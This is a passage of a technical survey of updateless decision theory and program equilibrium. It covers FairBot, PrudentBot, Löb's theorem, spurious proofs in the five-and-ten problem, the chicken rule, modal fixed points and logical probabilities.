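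The derivation uses only the two conditionals □A → B and □B → A, so the programs don't need to have the same code. They can be written in different programming languages and, under some conditions, can use different formal systems.

The argument does not depend on cooperation being good for anyone, as Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher on program equilibrium, points out in an interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in FairBot gives a program that defects if it can prove that the other program defects, and cooperates otherwise. By the same theorem, two copies of this program each prove that the other defects, so both defect.

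Oesterheld also describes a program that cooperates if it finds a proof that "if this program cooperates, the other program cooperates". Against an exact copy, both halves of the implication are the same statement, so the proof is trivial and doesn't need Löb's theorem. Extra spaces or a reordered test make the proof only slightly harder. This program's test is the closest in this literature to the updateless agent's question about what its own output implies.

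### Which programs should get cooperation?

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although FairBot could get 3 instead of 2 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot.

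For the second test, PrudentBot needs a stronger formal system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. For example, when the opponent is FairBot, the test depends on the fact that FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that Peano arithmetic doesn't prove falsehoods of this kind, which Peano arithmetic can't establish about itself.

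With Critch's payoffs, the program in each row gets the following against the program in each column:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the others in every column, but no program is best against all opponents. For any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X.

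Whether one should exploit CooperateBot is also debatable. Barasz and colleagues argue that people would defect without hesitation in many situations that could be described as a Prisoner's Dilemma against CooperateBot. For example, a cold virus that could mutate into something worse, but doesn't, is in effect a CooperateBot, and nobody feels obliged to reciprocate by infecting friends. But Oesterheld told Filan that an opponent's author may have had a reason to submit CooperateBot. The author might have picked at random between CooperateBot and a second program that cooperates only with those who cooperate with CooperateBot. In that case, a player who plans to defect against CooperateBot loses the second program's cooperation.

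### Searches with a length limit

FairBot as described searches through proofs of every length, which no computer can do. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for searches with a length limit. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a length limit that grows with k. Suppose the system proves that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then, by Critch's theorem, the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. The theorem requires f(k) to grow fast enough, and if the system encodes proofs efficiently, any f(k) that grows faster than the logarithm of k is enough.

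A bounded FairBot searches only proofs of up to k characters. Let p(k) be the statement that this FairBot cooperates with its own copy. If p(k) has a proof within the limit, the program finds it and cooperates, which makes p(k) true. The theorem therefore applies with f(k) = k, so two copies cooperate once k is large enough. With a very small k, they find no proofs and defect. Critch extends the result to programs with different code and different limits, provided both limits are large enough and each program searches further when its opponent's code is longer.

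Critch then imagines two such programs printing their answers at the same moment on computers in separate rooms. What one prints has no effect on the other, yet no program can collect 3 instead of 2 by printing "defect" against FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only after proving that the other program will. Nesov called this kind of link between outputs ambient control. Because the link is not causal, a causal decision theorist would say that either program could gain by defecting.

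Critch's theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists finding an explicit threshold for a particular formal system as an open problem, so it remains unclear how much searching cooperation would take in practice. More proving power isn't always an advantage, since an agent that can prove what a weaker predictor has output may treat that prediction as fixed.

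In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) fully specified one formal system and checked their results about it with the proof assistant Lean. They also determined the outcome of a match that Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had left open in 2022. The match is between DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which is another name for the length-limited FairBot, and CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), with the same length limit k for both.

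DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. The formal system treats the two actions symmetrically, so swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns each program into the other and each search's target into the other's. So either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, but DupocBot would have found a proof that CupodBot cooperates, which is impossible in a sound system. Therefore both searches fail for every k. DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

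Programs can also run each other instead of searching for proofs. If each only ran the other and copied its answer, they would never stop. Oesterheld's solution is a program that cooperates immediately with some small probability ε, and otherwise runs the opponent and copies what it does. When two of these programs meet, one of the nested runs eventually cooperates immediately and the runs above it copy that answer, so both programs cooperate. If ε is 0.01, this takes 99 nested runs on average. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld considers how such programs interact with those that search for proofs. A program that needs to prove "if I cooperate, the other does" can easily do so here, since the other program either cooperates immediately or copies it, and both then cooperate.

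### Agents that compare payoffs

FairBot follows a fixed rule that singles out cooperation regardless of the payoffs. Slepnev's agent compares payoffs, and this comparison interferes with the argument from Löb's theorem.

A commenter on Slepnev's post tried to extend the argument to two differently written payoff-comparing agents. Suppose there is a short proof that the agents return the same action. Then there are slightly longer proofs that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. So both agents will cooperate, which makes it true that they return the same action, and Löb's theorem should then show that a proof of this exists. Slepnev replied that the formal system can't prove the step "so both agents will cooperate". It would have to prove that neither agent also finds a proof of, say, "if I defect, I get 42", which would require proving its own consistency. Unlike FairBot, which cooperates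 if one particular proof exists, the payoff-comparing agent cooperates only if certain other proofs also don't exist.

One suggested repair was an agent that cooperates if it proves that cooperating yields more utility than defecting, and otherwise defects. Slepnev thought this would probably work against a copy but said it wasn't utility maximization, because only a proof in favour of cooperation can change the agent's action. Another commenter answered that the agent still defects whenever it can prove that defecting yields more utility, since a consistent system won't also prove the opposite. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the programmer at least knows which action to single out, but in a game with many actions the programmer would have to decide which outcome the agent should try to prove it can reach.

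That decision is hardest when the players' interests differ. Slepnev wrote that making the payoffs even slightly asymmetric "breaks everything", because players with different payoffs can't rely on facing the same problem, as the copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma could. More generally, Slepnev doubted that a utility-maximizing program could play every game well against itself. Its results would amount to a single correct solution to every bargaining problem, and the existing literature on bargaining made such a solution look very unlikely.

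Another of Slepnev's examples is a problem even though its payoffs are symmetric. Two programs that can read each other's code each name a whole number of dollars. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the amount its program named, and otherwise both get nothing. Two copies of a sensible program would each name 5. But if one player submits a program that always returns 9, a payoff-maximizing program will name 1, the best reply. The player who switched gets $9 instead of $5, so the pair of sensible programs wasn't a program equilibrium.

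A commenter defended taking the $1 when the stubborn program was submitted for reasons unrelated to whether the agent would give in, since refusing then only loses a dollar. But if someone submitted the program because they had worked out that the agent would give in, a policy of refusing would have led them to submit something else, and an updateless agent should take that into account. The commenter couldn't turn this into a formal argument.

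In later work on program equilibrium, Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem showing that programs can sustain any outcome that gives every player at least what it could secure if the others tried to punish it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one player might always cooperate while the other cooperates only 60 percent of the time. With Critch's payoffs, the first gets 1.2 on average and the second 2.4. Both do better than the 1 they would get from mutual defection, so a threat to defect against any other program can sustain this unequal arrangement. Proofs can enforce such an agreement, but they don't favour it over an equal one. Barasz and colleagues likewise say that the counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot in other games lead to a bargaining problem and offer no way to resolve it.

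Levine describes a different approach by Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. They ask whether players can change the actions and incentives they give their programs so that no player ends up worse off, without anyone having to predict how the programs will play. They found games in which this is possible and called such changes safe Pareto improvements. Players are compared with how they would have done if the programs had played the original game, so nobody has to say what a fair split would be.

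## Implications that hold only because their premise is false

Slepnev's proof search is safe because the agent notes every implication it can prove within the length limit before it compares any payoffs. An agent that searches differently can fail at a trivially easy decision. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent may take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and it cares only about the money:

```
def world():
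    if agent() == 10:
        return 10
    return 5
```

Suppose the agent looks for one payoff for each action, and the first proofs it finds are of these two implications:

- if agent() returns 5, then world() returns 5;
- if agent() returns 10, then world() returns 0.

The agent compares 5 with 0 and returns 5. This makes the second implication's premise false, so the implication is true and the formal system has proved nothing false. Researchers call a proof spurious when it is valid but the implication holds only because the agent won't take the action in the premise.

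If an implication overstates an action's payoff, the agent takes the action and makes the implication false. If it understates the payoff, the agent avoids the action, so nothing the agent does can refute the implication. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, the agent can't correct this mistake by thinking for longer. People may also have absurd ideas about actions they know they won't take. Someone asked to imagine choosing $5 over $10 might think "I'd have to be blind!", but this does no harm if they are taking the $10 anyway.

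### How a spurious proof can exist

Demski and Garrabrant show how a sound system can contain a proof that the $10 note pays nothing. Their example is an agent that searches for proofs of statements of the form "if agent() returns 5, world() returns x, and if agent() returns 10, world() returns y". The agent returns 5 if it finds such a proof with x greater than y, and 10 otherwise. Let P be the statement with x = 5 and y = 0.

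1. Suppose P has a proof that the search will reach.
2. The agent then finds a proof that favours the $5, and returns 5.
3. world() returns 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is true because agent() doesn't return 10.
4. So if P has such a proof, P is true.

Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves P. If the search is long enough, the agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

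Demski and Garrabrant admit that the example is slightly rigged, because the agent needs a proof to take the $5 but takes the $10 by default. They also consider an agent that accepts any proof about the payoffs and takes whichever action looks better. Its choice depends on the order in which it searches through proofs. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the ordinary proofs about this environment are very short.

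However, short proofs can also be spurious. Benja Fallenstein first pointed out that spurious proofs are a problem for updateless agents, and Slepnev constructed a case in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). In this case, the agent receives a proof from a separate search program. If the proof is valid and shows that one action yields u and every other action yields at most u, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it decides on its own. Action 1 yields 5, and any other action yields 10.

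The search program looks for a proof of a single statement, X: action 1 yields 5, and any other action yields at most 5. If X is provable, the program finds the proof, the agent takes action 1, and X becomes true. So by Löb's theorem, X is provable. The agent checks the proof, finds no mistake, and collects 5 instead of 10.

A programmer could produce this result by accident. Suppose the environment runs a long computation before it returns the 10. The ordinary proof that 10 is available becomes longer because it has to follow the computation. The spurious proof can ignore that part of the program, so it stays about as short. An agent that begins with the actions likely to have short proofs may therefore find the spurious proof first. If the environment returns 0 instead of 10 after the long computation, the same agent may choose correctly because of a spurious proof.

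### What the agent has to know about its own search

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, identifies the assumption about search order that such arguments need. The agent in question looks for one provable payoff for each action and then takes the action with the highest payoff. In the five-and-ten problem, the argument runs as follows:

1. Peano arithmetic proves that returning 5 yields 5, and also that the agent finds this proof.
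2. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves that agent() returns 5. It then proves that agent() doesn't return 10, and therefore that returning 10 yields 0.
3. The agent finds the proof that returning 10 yields 0, and so notes 0 as the payoff for that action.
4. The agent compares 5 with 0 and returns 5.

If there is a proof that the agent returns 5, then the agent returns 5. Because this implication is itself provable, Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists.

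Steps 1 and 3 require both that the proofs exist and that Peano arithmetic can prove which ones the agent will find. For step 3, Peano arithmetic must prove that if there is a proof that returning 10 gives payoff 0, the agent finds it before a proof of any other payoff for that action. The argument therefore depends on the search order. It can't work for every action, because a matching argument would then prove that the agent returns 10, and Peano arithmetic would be inconsistent.

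Readers of Slepnev's work have suggested filtering out the bad implications, for example by rejecting "if P then Q" when the shortest way to prove it is to refute P or to prove Q outright. In the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev replied that someone could defeat this test by altering the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Any guarantee of good behaviour would then depend on how the agent lists proofs.

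Another reader proposed reasoning as though each copy of the agent had a small chance of being a program that acts at random, so that every action would be possible. In Newcomb's problem, this works if the prediction and the choice always malfunction together. If they malfunction independently, choosing one box is probably an accident that the prediction didn't share, so box B is probably empty. Slepnev thought it unrealistic to assume that the copies' malfunctions are correlated in problems such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

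### The chicken rule and the halting oracle

Slepnev and Nesov's remedy prevents the formal system from proving that the agent won't take an action. Their model in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* gives the agent and the environment a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program will ever stop. The agent uses the oracle only to check whether statements are provable. A program that lists all proofs and stops when it reaches a proof of P will stop exactly if P is provable, so the agent only has to ask whether that program stops. The agent no longer needs a limit on proof length, which Slepnev disliked because the environment program doesn't determine what the limit should be.

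The agent then follows three steps:

1. If the system proves, for some action a, that agent() doesn't return a, return a at once.
2. For every action a, find a payoff u such that the system proves "if agent() returns a, then world() returns u". If some action has no provable payoff, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest payoff found in step 2.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, which Benson-Tilsen credits to Nesov and Slepnev described as playing chicken with the universe. If the agent's formal system proved that the agent doesn't return a certain action, the agent would return that action, making the theorem false. If the system ruled out several actions, the agent would return the first of them it checked, which would also make a theorem false. A sound system proves nothing false, so an agent with a sound system never triggers the rule and always goes on to step 2.

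The proof that this agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem has two lemmas.

The system proves that if `agent()` returns 1, `world()` returns 1,000,000, and that if `agent()` returns 2, `world()` returns 1,000. Slepnev's bounded search relies on these two proofs.

**Lemma 2.** The system proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose it also proved that if agent() returns 1, world() returns 42. By Lemma 1, returning 1 would make world() return both 42 and 1,000,000. Since world() returns only one value, the system could prove that agent() doesn't return 1. That would trigger the chicken rule, which can't happen in a sound system. The same argument applies to returning 2.

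In step 2 the agent therefore finds 1,000,000 for taking one box and 1,000 for taking both. It returns 1, and world() returns 1,000,000.

Slepnev first wrote that a proof of the extra payoff would make the system inconsistent, but changed this to "unsound" after a reader's correction, since a single false theorem isn't a contradiction. As with the bounded search, the agent can't use the correctness argument in its own reasoning. The system can't prove Lemma 2, because a system that proves that some statement is unprovable also proves its own consistency.

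### Optimal according to which system?

In a deterministic environment, an optimal decision is hard to define because every implication with a false premise about the agent's action is true. The oracle model defines optimality precisely. If the formal system proves that one action is optimal, Slepnev's agent returns that action.

This standard depends on the system the agent uses. Peano arithmetic can't prove which action the agent takes in Newcomb's problem. In a stronger system that proves Peano arithmetic sound, the argument above can be turned into a proof that the agent returns 1. That system can then also prove that returning 2 yields 42, or a billion, because the premise that the agent returns 2 is false. Comparing the actions makes sense only in a system too weak to prove which one the agent takes.

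The system can also be too weak to evaluate the actions. For example, an environment might reward action 1 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and action 2 if it isn't. An agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic can't prove the payoff of either action, so it gives up in step 2. It would choose action 1 if it had an added axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

One reader suggested that the agent could give such actions a utility of zero and continue. Slepnev agreed that this would work but was reluctant to call the result optimal. Actions without provable payoffs often occur in games between players with different interests, and Slepnev didn't want to imply that there was a good solution to those games.

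### Objections to the rule

Benson-Tilsen finds the chicken rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge by making sure its formal system can't predict what it will do, which would normally seem useful to know. A defender can answer that this self-knowledge causes the trouble, since an agent that can prove it won't take the $10 can also prove that taking the $10 implies anything.

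It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. If the system is sound, the rule never changes what the agent does, so it might look useless. But the agent can't prove that the rule never applies, because that would again amount to proving its system's consistency. Deleting the rule would also let spurious proofs back in. These points suggest reasons to keep the rule, but they don't show that the agent would arrive at them.

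Benson-Tilsen adds that the rule doesn't carry over easily to agents that use probabilities. The closest equivalent for them is to immediately take any action with probability zero, but in one framework this may only raise that probability to an infinitesimal amount.

A further difficulty emerged in 2013. Step 1 doesn't state the order in which the agent should check its actions, but the order matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the rule never applies. Suppose two agents have the same code, except that the first starts by checking for a proof that it doesn't defect, and the second for a proof that it doesn't cooperate. Peano arithmetic can't rule out its own inconsistency. If it were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so each agent would return the first action it checked. The first would defect and get 3, and the second would cooperate and get 0.

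This outcome will never occur, but it limits what Peano arithmetic can prove. Anything Peano arithmetic proves must also hold in the imagined case where Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. It therefore can't prove that the first agent gets 1 by defecting, because in that case the agent gets 3. It also can't prove that the second agent gets 2 by cooperating. The first agent has no provable payoff for defecting, so it gives up, although it would have cooperated with an exact copy of itself.

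Slepnev claimed the result only for the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma and said that non-identical programs were harder. Non-identical agents would still cooperate if Peano arithmetic could prove that they return the same action whenever it rules out some action for each of them. The programs of Barasz and colleagues can cooperate without identical source code, but their rules single out cooperation in advance.

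A variant of the five-and-ten problem exposes another weakness of the agent with the chicken rule. Taking the $5 pays 5, and taking the $10 pays 10 unless Peano arithmetic proves that the agent doesn't take the $10, in which case it pays nothing. A program that always takes the $10 gets 10, since no such proof exists for it, but the agent with the chicken rule takes the $5.

To see why, let S be the statement "if the agent takes the $10, Peano arithmetic proves that it doesn't". Suppose S is provable. Then Peano arithmetic proves that taking the $10 pays nothing and that taking the $5 pays 5. The $5 wins the comparison in step 3, so the agent takes the $10 only if the chicken rule makes it, which requires a proof in Peano arithmetic that the agent doesn't take the $10. So if S is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, S is therefore provable, and so is the implication that taking the $10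 pays nothing.

This environment is arguably unfair because it responds to what is provable about the agent and not only to what the agent does. But the agent gets no warning that anything is wrong, because it finds exactly one payoff for each action, as in Newcomb's problem, even though one of those payoffs comes from imagining that the chicken rule has applied.

### Which search orders are safe?

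Benson-Tilsen asked what happens without the chicken rule when the agent knows its search order. The agent again has an oracle for provability. For each action, it checks the possible payoffs in a fixed order and notes the first one that Peano arithmetic proves to follow from the action. It then takes the action with the highest noted payoff. The environment's payoff depends only on the action, and the true payoff of each action is provable.

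Under these assumptions, the agent notes either an action's true payoff or the first payoff on its list. If it notes a payoff listed before the true one, Peano arithmetic can prove two different payoffs for the same action, and therefore that the agent doesn't take that action. Peano arithmetic can then prove every payoff for the action, including the first on the list, so the agent notes the first.

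Benson-Tilsen uses this to predict the agent's choice from the true payoffs and the first payoffs on the lists. The agent passes over a better action for a worse one if the first payoff listed for the better action is lower than both the true payoff and the first listed payoff of the worse one. In the five-and-ten problem, this gives the following results:

| First payoff listed for taking $5 | First payoff listed for taking $10 | Note taken |
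|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 7 | 3 | $5 |
| −1 | 0 | $10 |
| 5 | 7 | $10 |

In the third row, the agent avoids the mistake even though the list for the $10 starts with 0. To establish by Löb's theorem that the agent doesn't take the $10, a proof in Peano arithmetic would have to show that the agent prefers the $5 whether it notes 5 or −1 for it. If the agent notes −1, it doesn't prefer the $5, because −1 is less than 0.

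To guarantee the best result, an agent that doesn't know the payoffs in advance must start every list with a value at least as high as any possible payoff. If Peano arithmetic then proved that the agent doesn't take some action, the agent would note the top value for that action. It would take that action or another one with the same noted value. Either way, a sound system would have proved something false, unless the top value was really available. This has the same effect as the chicken rule, so Benson-Tilsen concludes that playing chicken is the only way to win. The proof covers only this simple class of agents, and Benson-Tilsen calls it "some small evidence" that agents who know every logical consequence of their beliefs must limit their self-knowledge.

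### Searching for the best outcome first

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe an agent that needs no separate chicken rule. The agent goes through a finite list of outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it looks at each action in turn for a proof in Peano arithmetic that the action leads to that outcome, and it takes the first action for which it finds one. If it finds no such proof for any outcome, it takes a default action.

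In a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, the agent first looks for an action that provably yields a payoff of 3. Neither action does, because the copies always make the same choice. The agent then looks for an action that provably yields 2, finds that cooperating does, and cooperates.

Suppose Peano arithmetic proved that this agent doesn't take some action. Peano arithmetic would then also prove that the action leads to the best outcome, so the agent would have to take either that action or another that provably leads to the best outcome. It can't take the first, because Peano arithmetic is sound. So either the agent gets the best outcome or there is no action that it provably avoids.

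The method works only when the agent evaluates its own actions. Suppose High, Med and Low pay 3, 2 and 1, and someone uses the method to find the best action for a program that always returns Low. Peano arithmetic proves that this program doesn't return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3. If the method considers Med before High, it picks Med. Soares and Fallenstein take this as a reason to doubt that implications of this kind are the right way to reason about impossible suppositions.

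### The version in provability logic

Researchers can translate such agents into provability logic and work out what they do without needing a halting oracle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, this logic is used to study what arithmetical theories can express about their own provability. Its formulas combine connectives such as "not" and "if" with the box symbol, □, which means "is provable".

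*From halting oracles to modal logic* explains the translation for an agent with two actions. Applied to the five-and-ten problem, let A mean "the agent takes the $10" and U mean "the environment pays 10". The agent first checks whether taking the $10 provably yields 10, and takes it if so. If not, it takes the $5. The two programs then give these equivalences:

- A ↔ □(A → U)
- U ↔ A

Replacing U with A in the first line gives A ↔ □(A → A). Since A → A is a logical truth, it is provable, so A is true and the agent takes the $10.

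Every mention of A on the right side of the agent's equivalence is inside a box, so a theorem of provability logic guarantees that the equivalence has a solution, a formula that no longer mentions A. An ordinary computer program can find this solution and check whether it is true. The environment's formula can mention A outside a box because the environment can run the agent. The agent can't run the environment, so it has to use proofs to reason about the environment.

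*Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (Slepnev, posting as cousin_it, 2017) extends the method to any finite number of actions and outcomes. The agent collects every provable implication from an action to an outcome, then takes an action with the best implied outcome. If the problem is fair, meaning that every action provably leads to some outcome, the agent does at least as well as the problem allows.

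Slepnev claimed that this agent never proves a spurious implication, but Fallenstein gave a counterexample using the five-and-ten problem. If ties favour the $10, Peano arithmetic can prove that the agent takes it, and therefore that taking the $5 yields 10. This implication is spurious but harmless, because the agent already gets the best outcome. So the agent either gets the best outcome or finds no spurious implications. Abram Demski observed that the method implicitly contains a chicken rule, since an action that the agent provably avoids would appear to lead to the best outcome. Unlike the agent in the oracle model, this agent can sometimes prove what it will do and still choose well, which partly answers the complaint about self-knowledge.

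### Doing without an oracle

An agent can also avoid the chicken rule by proving lower bounds instead of exact payoffs. In *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, the agent spends a fixed time listing proofs that an action yields at least some rational number u, then takes the action with the highest proven bound. If the proof system is sound, the agent gets at least that much. In Newcomb's problem, it will eventually prove that taking one box yields at least 1,000,000. Taking both can't yield that much, so it takes one.

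A low bound that holds only because its premise is false does no lasting harm, since the agent keeps searching and can replace it with a higher one. An agent that also proves upper bounds, and stops once it can tell the actions apart, may stop before it finds the higher bound. For example, if it quickly proves that it won't take one box, it can then prove that taking one box yields exactly 0, compare this with 1,000 for taking both, and stop.

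The time limit is essential. Suppose an agent with a suitable oracle considers all provable lower bounds and reports an error if there is no highest one. If Peano arithmetic proved that the agent reports an error, it would also prove that the agent takes none of the actions. Every bound would then be provable for every action, so there would be no highest one, and the agent would report an error. It follows by Löb's theorem that the agent does report an error.

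A 2023 version of the chicken rule limits the search separately for each action. The agent goes through proofs in order of length, looking for one that establishes the action's payoff or one that shows it won't take the action. If it proves that it won't take the action, it takes it immediately. If it finds a payoff, it finishes checking proofs of that length and moves on to the next action. Once it has a payoff for every action, it takes the one with the highest payoff.

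Suppose the shortest proof of any payoff for an action has n characters. Then Peano arithmetic has no proof of n characters or fewer that the agent won't take that action, because the agent would find it and take the action. So the agent can't have derived the payoff by first proving that it won't take the action, though a short spurious proof of another kind could still mislead it. Searching somewhat further for a proof that it won't take the action gives more protection. If the search also covers the ordinary proof of the true payoff, any spurious payoff would contradict the true one, which would prove that the agent won't take the action and so make the agent take it. But the agent has no general way to know how far it must search for this.

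## Assigning probabilities to logical statements

An agent that chooses by proofs can't evaluate an action if it finds no proof of the action's payoff. Slepnev's bounded agent passes over such an action, and the agent in the halting-oracle model gives up. Benja Fallenstein encountered this problem in 2012 while considering a program that decides whether to rewrite itself. The theorems such a program needs tend to be just beyond what it can prove. The natural remedy is to assign a probability to every payoff the agent can't rule out and then maximize expected utility, as in Dai's original procedure. Fallenstein also suspected that an agent without such probabilities would be open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss.

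Ordinary probability theory can't supply these probabilities, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) applies this law to the 87,653rd digit of pi. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, so anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be equally certain about the digit. A reasoner who obeys the law already knows every theorem, which philosophers call logical omniscience. Such a reasoner would also know what its own program returns, so any implication that begins with the program returning something else would be true simply because its premise is false. Any method that an agent can run must give some theorems a probability below 1.

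### Fallenstein's logical worlds

Fallenstein's model starts with all sentences of Peano arithmetic up to a fixed length. A logical world marks each of these sentences as true or false. Most logical worlds are absurd. One might mark "1 + 1 = 2" as false, and another might mark both a sentence and its negation as true.

The model then uses a fixed number of theorems to remove some of the absurd worlds. Each logical world corresponds to one long sentence that asserts everything the world marks as true and denies everything it marks as false. The model discards a world if the negation of its sentence is among the listed theorems. The remaining worlds all get the same probability, so the probability of a sentence is the share of them that mark it as true.

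Fallenstein made both limits far too large to write out, and the number of theorems is vastly larger than the maximum sentence length. Both limits are finite, so a short program could in principle compute every probability. Many of the remaining worlds contain contradictions that would take even longer to find, so Fallenstein called them "impossible possible worlds".

To use these probabilities, the agent needs a list of the outputs it may return for each input. It also needs a list of environment programs, each with a weight p and the payoffs u that the program might return. It then takes five steps:

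1. List every policy.
2. If some policy has probability zero, meaning that the agent follows it in none of the remaining worlds, follow that policy at once.
3. Otherwise, calculate the expected utility of each policy m: EU(m) = Σ p × u × P(the environment program returns u, given that the agent follows m), summed over all environment programs and all their possible payoffs.
4. Pick the policy with the highest expected utility, breaking ties alphabetically.
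5. Return the output that this policy assigns to the input received.

This is Dai's UDT1.1 with the conditional probability in step 3 replacing the mathematical intuition module. Step 2 is a chicken rule for probabilities, which makes the agent follow a policy if that policy has probability zero. The rule never applies. One of the logical worlds marks every sentence correctly, and no theorem refutes that world because Peano arithmetic is sound. If step 2 made the agent follow a policy, the agent would also follow it in the correct world, so the policy's probability couldn't have been zero. The rule still ensures that step 3 never divides by zero. Because there are finitely many worlds, every policy also has an ordinary positive probability, and the infinitesimals that worried Benson-Tilsen in another framework don't arise.

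As in the oracle model, the rule partly protects against spurious proofs. A long enough list of theorems can't include both the ordinary implication that taking the $10 note yields 10 and a spurious one that it yields 0, because together they would reduce the probability of taking the $10 to zero. The list could still include the spurious implication without the ordinary one if the ordinary proof comes too late.

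The algorithm always stops because all of its searches are bounded. Fallenstein also assumed that Peano arithmetic can prove, well within the limit, that each environment program returns one of its listed payoffs if the agent returns an allowed output. Each environment program then has exactly one true payoff sentence in every remaining world, so the probabilities in step 3 add up to 1.

### A case with two sentences

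Suppose there are only two sentences, a ("the agent returns 1") and b ("the environment returns 10"). The agent's other option is to return 2, and the environment's other possible payoff is 0. This gives four logical worlds:

| a: the agent returns 1 | b: the environment returns 10 | Remains after a proof of "a implies b"? |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | yes |
| true | false | no |
| false | true | yes |
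| false | false | yes |

Before the agent has proved anything, each world has a probability of 1/4. One of the two worlds where a is true also has b true, so the probability of b given a is 1/2. Returning 1 and returning 2 each have an expected utility of 5.

A proof of "a implies b" removes the second world. The only remaining world where a is true also has b true, so the probability of b given a rises to 1 and returning 1 is now worth 10. The agent still has no proof about returning 2, but it can calculate the value without one. Since b is true in one of the two worlds where a is false, returning 2 is still worth only 5, so the agent returns 1.

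The proof also lowers the probability of a from 1/2 to 1/3, since a is true in only one of the three remaining worlds. Learning that returning 1 leads to a good outcome therefore makes the agent less confident that it will return 1. This doesn't affect its choice here, because in step 3 the agent considers only what happens given each policy.

### What the numbers depend on

Fallenstein offered the uniform prior, which starts every sentence at probability 1/2, for lack of a better idea and to have something definite to prove theorems about. Readers soon found reasons to doubt it. One objected that a long statement of the form "P or Q or R or …" should start higher because there are more ways for it to be true. Mathematicians don't start at 1/2 either. Yuan (2016) notes in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that before trying any division, a reasonable probability that a large number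 N is prime is about 1/ln N, or roughly 0.4 percent for a number near 10^100.

An agent can use theorems to correct its starting values, but the result depends on which theorems it has. Take the ten sentences saying that some distant digit of pi is 0, is 1, and so on up to 9. There are 1,024 ways to mark them true or false, each representing a possible world. If the theorems establish that exactly one sentence is true, ten worlds remain and each digit gets a probability of 1/10. If they establish only that no two are true together, the world in which all ten are false also remains, and each digit gets 1/11.

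The probabilities can also depend on how the sentences are encoded, because the encoding determines which sentences fit within the length limit. In the earlier example, there were four worlds before any proof. If the limit also admits a third sentence c that provably implies both a and b, the world where a and b are true splits into two, one where c is true and one where it is false. Since c must be false in the other three worlds, there are now five. The probability of b given a rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although nobody has learned whether c is true. Fallenstein guessed that the difference between any two fixed encodings would stay within a constant as the limits grew, but had no proof.

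It also isn't clear that the probabilities converge as the limits on sentence length and number of theorems grow. They do converge if the maximum sentence length stays fixed and the number of theorems increases, because there are finitely many worlds and each refutable one is eventually eliminated. But the agent can't use those final values, because with enough theorems, Peano arithmetic can simulate the agent and refute every policy except the one it follows. The agent's limit on theorems has to be below that point. Nobody in the discussion could show that the final values converge when the sentence length grows too.

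One reader proposed skipping the limit and defining the probability of x directly, as the chance that x is consistent with Peano arithmetic plus a random statement y. Here y is chosen from statements consistent with Peano arithmetic, with shorter ones more likely. Provable statements get 1 and refutable ones get 0, as they should. But if Peano arithmetic proves neither x nor its negation, both can be consistent with the same y, so their values add up to more than 1. The reader described these values as degrees of consistency.

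Another reader complained that the model avoided the hard problem of reconciling the probabilities that short proofs give with the certainties that longer proofs would give. Fallenstein replied that the aim was only to work out what maximizing expected utility under logical uncertainty could mean. For a problem that depended on a distant digit of pi, Fallenstein would have kept the logical worlds and left the prior unspecified, except to require that it assign sensible probabilities to the digit's possible values.

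### Weighting implications by the length of their proofs

At a 2013 Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop, Slepnev and Paul Christiano tried assigning probabilities to the implications. Slepnev's *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* starts from the observation that spurious proofs typically simulate the agent in full, while an ordinary proof only has to follow the action through the environment program and should usually be shorter.

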